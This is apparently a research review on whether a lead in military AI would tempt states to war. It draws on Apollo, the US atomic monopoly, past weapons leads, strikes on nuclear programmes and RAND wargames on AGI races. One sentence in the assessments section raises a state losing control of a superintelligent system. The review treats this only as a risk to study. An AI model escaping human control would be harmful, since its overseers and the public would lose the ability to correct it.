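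Kennedy wanted the smallest achievement that would convincingly show American superiority. He asked about a laboratory in space, a flight around the moon and a robotic moon landing. NASA told him that only a crewed moon landing offered a sure chance of beating the Soviet Union. The United States lacked a reliable heavy rocket in 1961, but such a distant goal gave its larger industry time to catch up.

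Private records leave little doubt that the United States went to the Moon for prestige. In May 1961 the heads of NASA and the Defense Department advised Kennedy that success in space brought prestige even if its scientific, commercial or military value was marginal. In a taped meeting in November 1962, Kennedy told NASA's head that he was "not that interested in space" and that only the hope of beating the Soviet Union justified the expense. The moon rockets were far more powerful than any plausible weapon required. Apollo cost about $98 billion in 2008 dollars, more than four times as much as the Manhattan Project. The United States stopped the landings in 1972, after it had won the race and relations with Moscow had changed.

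Apollo shows that a state can restore its prestige without fighting its rival. It is weaker evidence that such projects replace wars, because the United States and the Soviet Union both had nuclear weapons and neither could safely settle its rank by attacking the other. The United States also fought in Vietnam throughout the programme. In March 1965 John McNaughton, a senior Pentagon official, described 70% of the American aim there as avoiding a humiliating defeat. American leaders wanted to be seen as technically brilliant and as willing to stand by an ally under attack, and a moon landing could show only the first.

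Admiration for space flight depended partly on fear. An American survey of world opinion after Gagarin's flight found a strong feeling that the flight had increased Soviet military strength. Even people who knew too little to judge a missile could infer from the flight that the Soviet Union had good rockets.

### When a display is enough

Suppose that recognition as the leading power is worth 100 to Arden. Arden would lose 20 by publicly demonstrating its AI and 50 by fighting a small war, but the war would have a 90% chance of convincing other states. The war is worth 40 on average (90 less 50). If the demonstration had a 60% chance of convincing them, it would also be worth 40 (60 less 20). So a government that cared only about prestige would choose war if the demonstration's chance of success was below 60%.

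| Change to the example | War is the better choice if a demonstration's chance of success is below |
|---|---|
| None | 60% |
| Autonomous forces cut the cost of the war to 30 | 80% |
| Arden feels denied its rank and values recognition at 200 | 75% |
| Some states disapprove of war, so it has only a 60% chance of convincing others | 30% |

The invented numbers illustrate how four conditions work together. The first is whether outsiders can see the achievement. In the same taped meeting, Kennedy complained that the United States had built the world's best particle accelerator and "nobody knows anything about it". The second is whether rivals acknowledge it. *The Status of Status in World Politics* (MacDonald and Parent, 2021) reviews four books, including one in which Michelle Murray blames the worst spirals of competition on the refusal to recognise rising powers' claims. The political scientist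 Hans Morgenthau suggested "status bribes" to prevent such quarrels.

A state that feels denied its rank will sacrifice more for recognition. The last condition is that nothing short of victory could prove its strength. Japan probably met both conditions in 1894. Levy and Andrew Greve argue that it went to war with China chiefly to get the Europeans to accept it as a great power. Its modern army was unlikely to persuade them without having beaten a large opponent.

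### Secrecy and display in military AI

Dafoe and colleagues note that every kind of status depends on what others can observe. But a military advantage often depends on what an enemy doesn't know, so how hard it is for a state to gain status from military AI and keep its advantage depends on the kind of AI.

Autonomous forces present the greatest risk of a war fought for prestige. A parade of a thousand drones can't show that they would keep working while an enemy jammed their signals. Exercises are more convincing, but the host controls the conditions, so a government could still see a small war as the best proof.

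General AI offers an easier peaceful route to prestige, because a state can display a civilian achievement and let others infer the military strength behind it, as they did with Soviet rockets. But people have to be able to understand the achievement. A lead of a few percentage points on a test, like Kennedy's accelerator, is hard for most people to appreciate. When the AI program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol at the board game Go in 2016, anyone could see who had won. It was less obvious which country should get the credit, since AlphaGo's developers worked in London for an American company. A government that wants prestige from AI may therefore need a project that is publicly identified as its own.

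Such a display also shows rivals what a state's technology can do. If Arden's AI cured a disease or settled a famous scientific question, Brask's public might admire it, but Brask's generals might worry about what the same system could do to their submarines. Apollo was less risky in this respect because the moon rocket was too large to be a practical weapon. A general AI system has no such limit, so the demonstration that earns the most prestige may also give a rival the strongest reason to consider a preventive attack.

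## The historical record: what first holders of new weapons did

For four years the United States was the only country with nuclear weapons. It bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945, and the Soviet Union did not test a bomb until August 1949. This monopoly is the closest precedent for a large lead in military AI. It also met the most dangerous condition in the bargaining model, because American officials knew they would lose their advantage, possibly suddenly. Few expected to lose it as soon as they did. In July 1949 the CIA still thought the most likely date for a Soviet bomb was mid-1953.

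### The American nuclear monopoly

Several prominent people wanted the United States to use its atomic monopoly while it lasted. General Leslie Groves, who had run the American bomb project, wrote in 1946 that if the United States were realistic, it would destroy any unfriendly country's capacity to make atomic weapons before it became a threat. The philosopher Bertrand Russell, who later campaigned for nuclear disarmament, suggested threatening the Soviet Union with war unless it accepted international control of atomic energy. Winston Churchill, then out of office, privately urged the Americans in 1948 to tell the Soviets to leave eastern Germany or have their cities destroyed. The historian Gentile found that the idea of preventive war became widespread and influenced military planning. Leaders who favoured it were often cryptic about it, because Americans prided themselves on never striking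 first.

President Truman's government never adopted the idea. In 1946 the government proposed handing atomic energy over to an international authority. The Soviet Union refused, partly because the United States would have kept its bombs until inspections were working. Two years later the armed forces asked for custody of the bombs, but Truman left the weapons with a civilian agency.

Truman also had little to attack with. The United States had nine bombs in mid-1946, 13 a year later and about 50 in mid-1948, all stored unassembled. Assembling one took 39 people two days, and only about 30 aircraft could carry them. American planners expected the Soviet army to overrun most of western Europe soon after a war began. In 1948 the Joint Chiefs of Staff set up a committee to estimate what an atomic offensive would achieve. According to the historian Holloway, its answer, in May 1949, was that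 even dropping atomic bombs on seventy cities would not be enough to defeat the Soviet Union. Planners wrote that assumption into the next emergency war plan.

After the Soviet test, a team led by the State Department official Paul Nitze drafted a new strategy in a top-secret report, NSC-68 (1950). By early 1950 Nitze thought war had become much more likely than the previous autumn, according to *America's Cold Warrior*, a book about him. NSC-68 still rejected a deliberate war. Nitze's team doubted that atomic bombing would make the Soviet government surrender, and they expected the Soviet army to take most of Europe and Asia anyway. They also thought many Americans would find a surprise attack repugnant. NSC-68 instead called for a rapid military build-up, because the Soviet Union might be able to launch a surprise atomic attack within four or five years.

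The Truman administration disavowed or suspended officials who argued for war in public. In August 1950 the navy secretary, Francis Matthews, said in a speech that the United States should be willing to start a war to compel cooperation for peace, and the State Department disowned the remark. A few days later the air force suspended the head of its war college, Orvil Anderson, who had told a newspaper that he could destroy the Soviet atomic bases in a week if ordered to. Truman told the country that preventive war was a weapon of dictators.

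Limited military capability explains American restraint well in 1948 but less well afterwards. The United States had about 300 atomic bombs by mid-1950. By 1953 it had more than 1,000, while the Soviet Union had perhaps 120 and few ways of getting them to America. American troops were fighting China in Korea for much of that time. President Eisenhower's government discussed preventive war again and formally rejected it in 1954. But by then the Soviet Union could have destroyed much of western Europe, so a war would still have been ruinous for America's allies.

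The moral objection was probably sincere, since Nitze's team included it in a secret paper that the public would not see. But it applied only to starting a war, and the same government was ready to bomb seventy cities if the Soviet Union started one. The United States also had no pressing aim that required a war. It produced close to half of the world's industrial output, occupied Japan and part of Germany, and could resist Soviet expansion through aid and alliances. Victory would have left it trying to occupy the largest country on earth.

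Each of these reasons made the others easier to accept. Truman's generals couldn't offer him a quick victory with few losses, so he never had to turn one down. His conduct shows that a temporary monopoly doesn't always lead to preventive war, but it is weak evidence of how a government would act if its AI could disarm its rival.

### What the monopoly won

The United States got surprisingly few concessions from having the atomic bomb. Its secretary of state, James Byrnes, hoped in September 1945 that the bomb would make Soviet diplomats more accommodating. The Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, joked about it and conceded nothing important. Over the next three years the Soviet Union tightened its control of eastern Europe, including Czechoslovakia, where communists seized power in February 1948. That June it blockaded West Berlin.

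During the Berlin blockade, Truman sent bombers to Britain of the type that had attacked Hiroshima, but these planes could not carry atomic bombs. Stalin kept up the blockade for almost a year and ended it only after American and British aircraft had shown they could supply the city. The American atomic monopoly may have been one reason he didn't shoot those aircraft down. It may also have deterred an invasion of western Europe, but historians don't know whether he wanted one. Stalin responded to the bomb mainly by speeding up work on his own.

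In *Tempting Fate*, Avey asks why states without nuclear weapons so often defy states that have them. His cases include Berlin, China's attack on American troops in Korea in 1950, and the Egyptian and Syrian attack on Israel in 1973. He argues that the weaker side works out what would provoke a nuclear strike and stays short of it. A strike has drawbacks even for a state that nobody can retaliate against, since it may kill the people the state wants to protect, anger neutral countries or encourage others to build bombs. A defiant government can keep those drawbacks greater than the benefits by limiting its aims. On this account, a weak country has more freedom to resist than a strong one because it threatens the nuclear power less.

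An AI leader would face the same difficulty if its advantage lay in a weapon too destructive to use in a dispute over a fishing zone, but much less if it lay in drones or cyberattacks, which it could use on a small scale. Most military AI is of the second kind, so the modest gains from the nuclear monopoly probably understate what an AI leader could extract from weak countries.

### Battleships and machine guns

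Britain had a shorter lead in battleships. HMS *Dreadnought*, which entered service in December 1906, carried ten heavy guns, while older battleships usually had four, and its steam turbines made it faster. Germany's first comparable ship was ready nearly three years later. The new design made every existing battleship look out of date. Britain owned the most of those, so it had partly wiped out its own advantage in numbers.

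The head of the Royal Navy, Admiral John Fisher, suggested to King Edward VII that Britain should destroy the German fleet in harbour before it grew larger. The king told him he must be mad. The government chose to outbuild Germany instead, and by 1914 Britain had about 29 ships of the new types to Germany's 17. Britain used its lead for display and deterrence. The naval race embittered relations between the two countries and helped push Britain towards France and Russia. But Germany had given up trying to match the British fleet two years before the war, and the war began in the Balkans.

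European armies used their lead in firearms far more violently. At Omdurman in Sudan, in September 1898, a British and Egyptian army of about 25,000 with machine guns, artillery, modern rifles and gunboats fought some 50,000 soldiers of the Mahdist state. It killed about 10,000 Sudanese and lost 48 men. Britain already wanted to control the Nile and keep France out of Sudan, and many Britons wanted revenge for General Gordon, whom the Mahdists had killed in 1885. The weapons let Britain pursue these aims with few losses on its own side.

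Two weeks later the same British commander, Herbert Kitchener, went up the Nile to Fashoda, where a French officer with little more than a hundred soldiers had raised the French flag. Kitchener could have destroyed them quickly, but he was polite to them. The two governments negotiated while Britain prepared its fleet for war, and France withdrew in November. The French expedition was far weaker than the Mahdist army, but attacking it would have meant war with a great power.

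Weaker countries could also buy the weapons. In 1896 Ethiopia, which had imported tens of thousands of modern rifles, routed an invading Italian army at Adwa and stayed independent. Italy invaded again in 1935 with aircraft and poison gas, which Ethiopia lacked, and conquered the country. Italian governments had wanted Ethiopia for forty years, and their success depended largely on the gap in weapons at the time.

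### Precision strikes and drones

The Gulf War of 1991 showed how far ahead the United States was in stealth aircraft, guided bombs and the sensors that direct them. Iraq started that war by invading Kuwait, so the American lead didn't cause it. But over the next two decades the United States bombed Bosnian Serb forces in 1995, Serbia in 1999 and Libya in 2011, and it struck Iraq several times before invading it in 2003. NATO's campaign against Serbia lasted 78 days with no allied combat deaths, and Serbia gave up control of Kosovo.

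The collapse of the Soviet Union in 1991 makes these wars hard to interpret, because the United States gained its technological lead and lost its main opponent in the same year. Either could explain why it intervened more freely. Guided weapons did change which options a president could consider. Congress and the public were unlikely to support a ground war over Kosovo, and Clinton at first publicly ruled one out. The government already had humanitarian and political aims in the Balkans, and the new weapons let it pursue them with almost no American casualties. In Iraq after 2003, the same weapons were of little help against insurgents, who killed thousands of American soldiers.

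Throughout this period the United States avoided fighting Russia or China. It also did not attack North Korea in 1994, although William Perry, the defence secretary, later said his government had been ready to risk war over the North's nuclear programme.

Armed drones also made force politically easier to use. The United States began using them in Afghanistan in 2001 and carried out more than 400 drone strikes in Pakistan between 2004 and 2018. It was responding to the September 11 attacks, but without drones it would probably have made far fewer attacks inside a country that it was not at war with and did not want to invade. So a lead in weapons can make a state use more force even if it doesn't give the state a new enemy.

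Uncrewed aircraft can also make it easier not to retaliate. Iran shot down a large American surveillance drone in June 2019, and President Trump called off a retaliatory air strike. He said the strike might have killed 150 people and would have been out of proportion to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. Calling it off would have been much harder if a pilot had died.

Azerbaijan had a temporary lead in drones over Armenia in 2020, when it recaptured territory around Nagorno-Karabakh that it had lost in the 1990s. The dispute was a generation old, and drones gave Azerbaijan a good chance of winning a war over it. Of the cases here, this one is the most similar to a state with an unsettled claim gaining a modest lead in AI. Armenia had no nuclear weapons, and its ally, Russia, stayed out of the fighting.

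### Statistics on nuclear weapons and conflict

A few cases can mislead, so political scientists have also compared large numbers of disputes. Avey reports one count of wars from 1945 to 2010 that found 16 between a nuclear state and a non-nuclear one, and 19 in which neither side had nuclear weapons. But far fewer pairs of countries include exactly one nuclear state. Today's nine nuclear states and the other 184 members of the United Nations form about 1,700 pairs with one nuclear member and about 16,800 with none. Wars are therefore far more frequent per possible pair when one side has nuclear weapons. The weapons may not be the cause, because nuclear states include the strongest countries in the world, and strong countries have quarrels in more places.

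*Questioning the Effect of Nuclear Weapons on Conflict* (Bell and Miller, 2015) re-examined a 2009 study whose results implied that two nuclear states were 2.7 million times less likely to fight a war than two states without nuclear weapons. It traced that figure to a computational error. With a better method, two nuclear states were not significantly less likely to go to war than other pairs. Pairs in which only one state had nuclear weapons weren't more prone to war either, but they had more low-level conflict, such as threats and border clashes.

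In a summary of the research, Bell and Miller (2013) write that nuclear states seem to acquire wider interests and then quarrel with countries they had not fought before. They found no sign that states regularly use the bomb as a shield to attack stronger opponents that had previously deterred them. If advanced military AI had the same effect, the first state to have it would get into disputes with small countries further from home and leave its old rival alone.

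*Does the Bomb Really Embolden* (2023) casts doubt on that finding. Bell and Miller pooled every possible pair of states in one comparison, though most pairs have no reason to fight. The United States and Iraq differ from Bolivia and Nepal in many ways besides nuclear weapons. When the 2023 paper used other methods to account for such differences, the evidence that nuclear states are more aggressive was no longer robust, but the evidence that other states are less likely to start conflicts with them still was. Atwell and Logan (2026), in *Shadow Wars in the Shadow of the Bomb*, argue that earlier results conflict because researchers overlooked indirect conflict, and they find more of it between pairs of nuclear states.

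How long a state has had the weapon may matter too. Horowitz (2009), in *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons and International Conflict*, found that new nuclear states are more likely to respond in kind when challenged, and that other states are more likely to respond in kind to their challenges. Both effects reverse with time. A plausible explanation is that governments need years to learn what a new weapon lets its owner do. Few states have built nuclear weapons, so one or two unusual cases could account for much of the pattern, but it fits the worry that the first years of an AI lead would be the most dangerous.

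### Whether nuclear states get their way

Researchers disagree more sharply about coercion. In 2013 Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann examined 210 threats that states made between 1918 and 2001 to force another state to change its behaviour. Nuclear states succeeded about 20% of the time and other states about 32%. In a statistical test that controlled for other differences, nuclear states were no more likely to succeed than the rest.

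Matthew Kroenig reached nearly the opposite conclusion in the same journal issue. He studied 20 crises between nuclear-armed states. Some involved more than two such states, so there were 26 pairs of opponents, and he counted each pair from both sides to get 52 observations. The state with more warheads got what it wanted more than half the time, compared with about one time in six for the state with fewer. On the political science blog Duck of Minerva, he calls the relationship strong and unambiguous. Avey also cites Kyle Beardsley and Victor Asal, who found that nuclear states tend to prevail quickly in crises against non-nuclear opponents.

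These results can all be right because the researchers counted different things. A state can win a crisis by making its opponent drop a demand. That is successful deterrence, so it wouldn't appear in a list of threats meant to change an opponent's behaviour. Kroenig's 52 observations are also not all independent, since most nuclear crises involved the United States or the Soviet Union.

*Compelling with the Bomb* (Downes and Glaser, 2024) identifies a more basic problem. Governments choose whether to enter a crisis and whether to stay in it, and those that expect to lose tend to give way early. Suppose Arden, a hypothetical state that leads in AI, wants something from ten countries. Eight yield as soon as its ambassador asks. The other two refuse, and still refuse after Arden threatens them publicly. A researcher who counts public threats would record two failures and miss the eight successes.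 A state can therefore have a great deal of influence even if its threats rarely succeed.

### Attacks on nuclear programmes

States have sometimes used force to keep others from acquiring a weapon. Fuhrmann, in *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, counts more than a dozen attacks on nuclear sites in non-nuclear states since 1941, and also lists attacks that governments seriously considered but did not carry out. The table gives examples of both and adds the 2025 strikes on Iran.

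| Attacker or would-be attacker | Target | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Britain and its allies, 1942–44 | Heavy-water plant in German-occupied Norway | Repeated attacks during the war |
| United States, early 1960s | China's bomb programme | Considered using tactical nuclear weapons or Taiwanese saboteurs, then held back |
| Soviet Union, 1969 | China, which already had nuclear weapons | Considered it during a border crisis, then held back |
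| Israel, 1981 | Iraq's Osiraq reactor | Destroyed it in a single raid |
| India, 1982–87 | Pakistan's enrichment plant at Kahuta | Indira Gandhi approved a strike but called it off |
| United States, 1994 | North Korea | Prepared for war, then reached an agreement |
| Israel, 2007 | Syria's reactor at al-Kibar | Heavily damaged it before it started operating |
| Israel and the United States, 2025 | Iran's enrichment sites | Bombed them during a twelve-day war |

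Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010), in *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, tested what made attacks on nuclear programs likely between 1941 and 2000. They combined actual attacks with serious plans because there were so few of either. States were more likely to attack or consider attacking a country they had fought before, one with a highly autocratic government, or one whose foreign policy interests differed from their own. The estimated effect of past violence was 2.845, nearly three times its standard error of 1.006. According to a record of replications of the study, Fox and colleagues later obtained the same numbers from the original data and code. This confirms that the published figures come from that data and code, but it doesn't rule out a mistake in the code. Bell and Miller could also reproduce the results of the flawed 2009 study from its author's files.

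Fuhrmann and Kreps also found that the prospect of retaliation and international condemnation did not deter attackers. Fuhrmann's own cases make this hard to accept as a general rule. The United States left China and North Korea alone partly because it expected the military costs to be too high. India feared condemnation, and President George W. Bush refused to order a U.S. strike on the Syrian reactor because he expected a severe political backlash. The statistical test counted serious planning as well as actual attacks, so it may mainly show that risk doesn't stop governments from planning attacks, although the cases suggest that it does stop some from carrying them out.

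States that attacked nuclear programmes were usually stronger than their targets. Using data from 1950 to 2000, Jung found that states become targets once they start developing nuclear weapons, and that existing nuclear states are especially likely to attack them. *Unfair fights* found that a larger initial gap in power made preventive conflict over a new nuclear programme more likely. A few weaker states planned or attempted attacks on a stronger state's programme. Egypt planned to bomb Israel's reactor at Dimona in 1967, Libya looked for help to do so in 1981, and Iraq fired missiles at it in 1991 and missed.

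These cases support the fear that the leader will attack, whereas in the story of Arden and Brask the laggard strikes first. A leader may bomb a weaker country's programme to keep its lead while that country can do little in return, but a laggard that wants to stop the leader usually lacks the means. China could do much more damage to American data centres than Libya could to Dimona, so the pattern is a poor guide to how China would behave, but it is a reasonable guide to the risks for a middling power that tried to build advanced AI against a leader's wishes.

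### The 2025 strikes on Iran

In *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities* (January 2012), Fuhrmann and Kreps judged an attack on Iran less likely than the news coverage implied. Only two countries had suffered attacks on their nuclear facilities in peacetime, Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007. Both had fought several wars against Israel, whereas Iran had never fought Israel directly. Fuhrmann and Kreps also doubted that bombing would work, because Iran had spread its programme over many sites, perhaps including secret ones.

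For 13 years no such attack came. Then Iran and Israel exchanged direct missile and air strikes in April and October 2024, which gave them the history of violence they had lacked. Israel attacked Iran on 13 June 2025, hitting nuclear sites and killing senior commanders and nuclear scientists. On 22 June American bombers dropped 14 of the world's largest conventional bombs on the underground plants at Fordow and Natanz, while a submarine fired cruise missiles at Isfahan. Iran gave warning before firing missiles at an American base in Qatar, and a ceasefire followed two days after the American raid. About a thousand Iranians and about thirty Israelis died.

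Israel's attack, which it called preemptive, was closer to what scholars call preventive war, because Iran had no bomb to launch, although Israeli leaders said it could build one quickly. The attackers' technical lead made the operation far easier than it would once have been. Israel gained control of the air over western Iran within days, and only the United States had the aircraft and bombs that could reach Fordow. But both governments had opposed an Iranian bomb for decades, so their lead better explains how they attacked than why they wanted to.

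The results were also limited. The Pentagon estimated that the strikes had delayed the programme by up to two years. Inspectors could no longer account for more than 400 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, and Iran suspended its cooperation with them. An attack on a rival's AI programme could have the same drawback, since the rival would probably keep its engineers and its motive and become harder to monitor.

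In *Nuclear Opportunism*, Park argues from the conflicts of 2025 that nuclear weapons now encourage states to keep using limited conventional force because they expect the other side to avoid total war. Iran's war and the May clash between India and Pakistan fit this argument. But one year is a small sample, and Bell and Miller found little evidence of this effect between nuclear states in earlier decades.

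### How far the precedents apply to AI

Historians and political scientists disagree about whether to draw general lessons from cases like these. In *Nuclear Weapons and American Grand Strategy*, Gavin (2019) writes that good historians embrace uncertainty and context, which disappoints officials who want guidance. He has urged researchers to study documents instead of statistics. On the website Good Authority, Sechser and Fuhrmann reply that he underrates quantitative analysis.

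Gavin has the stronger argument about the nuclear monopoly, because there has been only one, which is too few for statistical analysis. Historians can also learn from documents why governments abandoned plans that would otherwise leave no trace. Sechser and Fuhrmann's statistical approach is more useful for studying threats and smaller disputes, where anyone relying on a few famous crises could choose the ones that suit their argument.

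The comparison of battleships, machine guns, guided bombs and drones can't show how often a lead causes a war. It includes a leader that stayed at peace with its main rival as well as leaders that attacked, but it isn't a random sample, and a different choice of weapons would give a different proportion of wars. Nearly all the leaders were also rich and powerful before they had the new weapon, which may explain much of what they did with it. The contrast between Omdurman and Fashoda is more informative than any count, since the army, the commander and the month were the same and only the opponent differed.

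AI also differs from any single weapon because no event like a nuclear test marks the moment when a rival's AI becomes dangerous. Nuclear tests are easy to detect, and American leaders knew within weeks of the Soviet test in August 1949 that their monopoly was over. A government facing a rival's AI would have much poorer information when deciding whether to act.

The atomic bomb was so destructive that Truman could find almost no use for it short of total war. An AI lead of the present size would mostly add to the kinds of force that states already use often, so drones and guided bombs are a better precedent for it than the atomic bomb. The nuclear monopoly becomes the closer comparison if AI ever threatens another great power's survival. Even then, the leading state might have reason to believe that it could win quickly, and Truman had no such reason in 1948.

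## Expert assessments, exercises and game models of an AI lead

Earlier weapons could not do the work of a scientist or a spy, so history is a limited guide to AI. Some researchers have tried to study an AI lead directly by reasoning through scenarios, asking people to play government advisers, and modelling the race as a game with payoffs. Much of this work comes from RAND, an American research organisation that has worked on nuclear strategy since the early Cold War.

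### Keeping a monopoly or preventing one

Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, ask whether the race for AGI could cause a preventive war. They assume rapid technical progress and study its political effects. After examining three scenarios, they conclude that such a war is unlikely in absolute terms. They also find that a state is more likely to start a preventive war to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from gaining one.

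In the story of Arden and Brask, the lagging state bombed the leader's data centres while it still could. Burdette and Demelash think it more likely that Arden would build AGI first and then attack Brask to stop it from catching up.

Their framework has four variables (quoted in Clark, 2025, *Import AI 430*). A government considers how it expects power to shift, how well different kinds of preventive action would work, how much it would lose by taking them, and whether conflict with the rival is coming anyway. The last includes the fear that a stronger rival will make excessive demands, which is the commitment problem again.

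The first three variables suggest why a state with a monopoly might be the more likely attacker. Before anyone has AGI, Brask's leaders would have to attack a stronger country on the basis of a forecast. Once Arden has AGI, its leaders know what the technology can do because they are using it. They may also have better cyber weapons and better defences against retaliation, so force looks more likely to work and less damaging to Arden.

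The fourth variable suggests the opposite, because Brask might end up at Arden's mercy, while Arden would only return to the rough equality it had before. For Arden to attack, its leaders would have to believe that Brask would be dangerous once it had AGI, and not merely equal. If Brask could still retaliate with nuclear weapons, an attack by either state could be ruinous. The finding therefore ranks two unlikely events, and giving more weight to fear than to opportunity could reverse the order.

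The working paper compares the chances of preventive war, while the later version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, compares the chances of preventive attack. A cyberattack that ruins a rival's training run is a preventive attack, but it may not lead to war. The leading state's temptation to use force could therefore be fairly strong even if war is unlikely.

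### How much depends on what leaders believe

Burdette and Demelash find that a preventive attack is most likely if leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages. The risk is higher still if they also expect the change to be rapid and the first country's advantage to last. If AI spreads slowly through the economy and the armed forces, a country that is behind has time to catch up and less reason to attack.

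Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, sees a dilemma for people who advise governments. Convincing leaders that AGI will transform the balance of power may make an attack more likely, but keeping quiet means hoping that the technology turns out to be stabilising. Silence is probably the worse choice, because leaders would still find out, perhaps in the middle of a crisis and from a company with a commercial interest. They would then have had no time to negotiate limits or consider whether an attack would work.

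Uncertainty about AGI could make states more or less likely to attack. RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general*, a Spanish-language notice of another RAND paper, includes the argument that not knowing what AGI will do could make the pressure to attack especially strong. But leaders may hesitate to take a great risk when they can't tell how large or how close the danger is. History gives some support to this second possibility, since several governments considered attacking nuclear programmes and then held back.

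One remedy is to make an attack less useful. Burdette and Demelash suggest dispersed, hardened data centres with spare capacity, so that destroying a few buildings would not stop a country's progress. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, build a strategy on this idea, borrowing from the measures that steadied the Cold War nuclear rivalry. The strategy, which they don't offer as a way to win the race to AGI, is meant to let the United States absorb attacks on its AI industry and counter an opponent's AI-enabled forces, whoever gets there first.

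Hendrycks and colleagues proposed nearly the opposite, that each side's AI projects should remain open to sabotage. The better policy depends on which attack is more likely. Hardening Arden's data centres makes a first strike less tempting to Brask, but it does nothing to restrain Arden and might make Arden bolder. If Burdette and Demelash are right that the monopolist is more likely to attack, its rival's resilience matters more than its own.

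### Reasons for doubt and for worry

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, give several reasons to doubt that fear of a rival's AI would lead to preventive war. Superintelligence is still theoretical, and officials with no experience of it are likely to dismiss it as science fiction. An attack might not eliminate the rival's programme. China and the United States both have nuclear weapons, and it is hard to imagine either going to war over what looks like harmless research.

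Such an attack would face large practical obstacles. According to *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay by a RAND researcher, neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Intelligence about the other side's progress would rarely be good enough to justify a war, and there is no obvious threshold for when to attack. The argument about targets is convincing if the attacker wants to destroy a whole industry, but weaker if the most advanced system runs in a handful of places or the attacker wants only a few months' delay.

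Rendall and colleagues think that two of these obstacles could weaken. If a rival's AI systems were clearly improving themselves very quickly, officials could no longer treat superintelligence as fiction. Governments have also accepted a risk of nuclear war before, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when it demanded that the Soviet Union remove its missiles from the island. But President Kennedy chose a naval blockade over an air strike or an invasion, so the crisis is better evidence that a government will take grave risks to prevent a shift in power than that it will start the fighting. Kennedy also had photographs of the missiles, and a government worried about AI would have more trouble finding evidence that clear.

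A war over Taiwan is a more immediate danger. Taiwan makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, and China claims it as its territory. Rendall and colleagues expect an AI race to worsen existing tensions and make a crisis in the Taiwan Strait more likely to become a war. This could happen even if no leader believed in superintelligence.

Rendall and colleagues also say AGI might reduce the danger by helping inspectors monitor arms control agreements and by letting countries make binding commitments. That would ease the commitment problem, but only if the technology arrived before the crisis.

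A state might build superintelligence and then lose control of it, a risk that these assessments, exercises and game models include but most studies of war leave out. Whether the state wanted war or prestige would then matter little.

### When a lead tempts its holder

A RAND team that included Burdette and Karl Mueller set out a wider range of dangers in *Six Ways AI Could Cause the Next Big War*, an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. In RAND's summary, three of the six could tempt a state that is ahead:

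- AI could give a state such large military or economic advantages that its leaders saw new opportunities for aggression.
- AI could reduce the deaths and expense of war, which would remove one of the main reasons not to start one.
- AI could cause economic and social upheaval, and leaders might try to turn public anger against a foreign enemy.

The other three are preventive war, accidents with military AI systems, and bad or very hawkish advice from software that helps leaders make decisions.

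A government can become more willing to attack because it is more likely to win or because it expects smaller losses from the war. Suppose Arden wants an island that belongs to a small neighbour. The island is worth 100 to Arden, which has a 50% chance of taking it and would suffer losses of 60 whether or not it won. On average, attacking is worth −10, so Arden does not attack. If better targeting raises its chance to 70%, attacking is worth 10. The value is the same if its chance stays at 50% but autonomous boats reduce its losses to 40. With both changes, attacking is worth 30.

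Now suppose the neighbour has a nuclear-armed protector, and that an attack carries a 5% risk of a nuclear war in which Arden would lose 990. This risk lowers the value of attacking by about 50, from 30 to about −20, which is enough to cancel a large improvement in Arden's army.

The RAND team lists many dangers but concludes that none is likely to trigger a major war directly. It expects leaders to keep managing crises rather than escalating them, and nuclear weapons to keep discouraging aggression. It also counts on institutions, human oversight and arrangements for handling crises. Nuclear deterrence is the strongest of these reasons, but it applies least to countries without nuclear weapons or a nuclear ally. Institutions are weaker protection because the leading state may be able to ignore them. The conclusion is therefore compatible with an AI leader fighting several small wars, since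 it covers only major ones.

Upheaval at home is a danger with or without a military lead. A country that automates faster than its rivals might lose jobs sooner and also have the better army, which could give its government both a motive and the means for aggression. But a government that fears unrest might equally want to keep its soldiers and money at home.

These four assessments are not fully independent, because they have contributors in common. Burdette co-wrote both the study of preventive attack and the six pathways. Mueller worked on the six pathways and the Rideout strategy, and wrote the chapter on leaders' beliefs about AGI in the collection by Kreps and colleagues. All four assessments stress that war is unlikely and that beliefs matter, but their agreement represents one well-considered school of thought rather than four separate confirmations.

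### What players did in exercises

An exercise can show how people respond when they have to make a decision instead of writing about one. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six runs of a RAND exercise called Two Moonshots. Participants met under a simulated National Security Advisor and recommended a course of action to the US president. They first received intelligence reports that the Chinese Communist Party had decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months. Later they learned that a leading American company believed it had already reached AGI and wanted direct government help.

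Participants who thought AGI would give the first country to develop it a lasting advantage favoured a more aggressive response, one too fast for the government's usual procedures. This belief also affected how seriously they considered measures that might help American AI but make relations with China less stable in a crisis. Participants who worried more about AI's threat to humanity were willing to trade some of America's advantage for an understanding with China.

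The result fits Burdette and Demelash's claim about beliefs, but it can't show that the beliefs caused the choices. People who already favour a hard line on China may also be quicker to accept that AGI would be decisive. It would be better to give randomly chosen groups different briefings about AGI and compare their recommendations. "Aggressive" also covers much more than attacking. Participants often proposed more investment, looser energy regulation and access for AI companies to classified data.

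The second part of the exercise is more relevant to what a leader would do, because an American company had apparently won. Participants wanted to know whether its claim was true and whether the advantage would last. A real government would probably start with the same questions, which suggests that the first weeks of an AI lead might bring confusion rather than war. But the exercise ended before anyone had to decide what to do with an undisputed advantage.

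Intelligence Rising is a longer game in which players, usually in four teams, compete to build what the designers call radically transformative AI. According to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025), the teams represent the main actors in the AI race, including governments such as those of China and the United States. In *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024) describe 43 games they ran between September 2020 and July 2024, with almost 200 hours of play.

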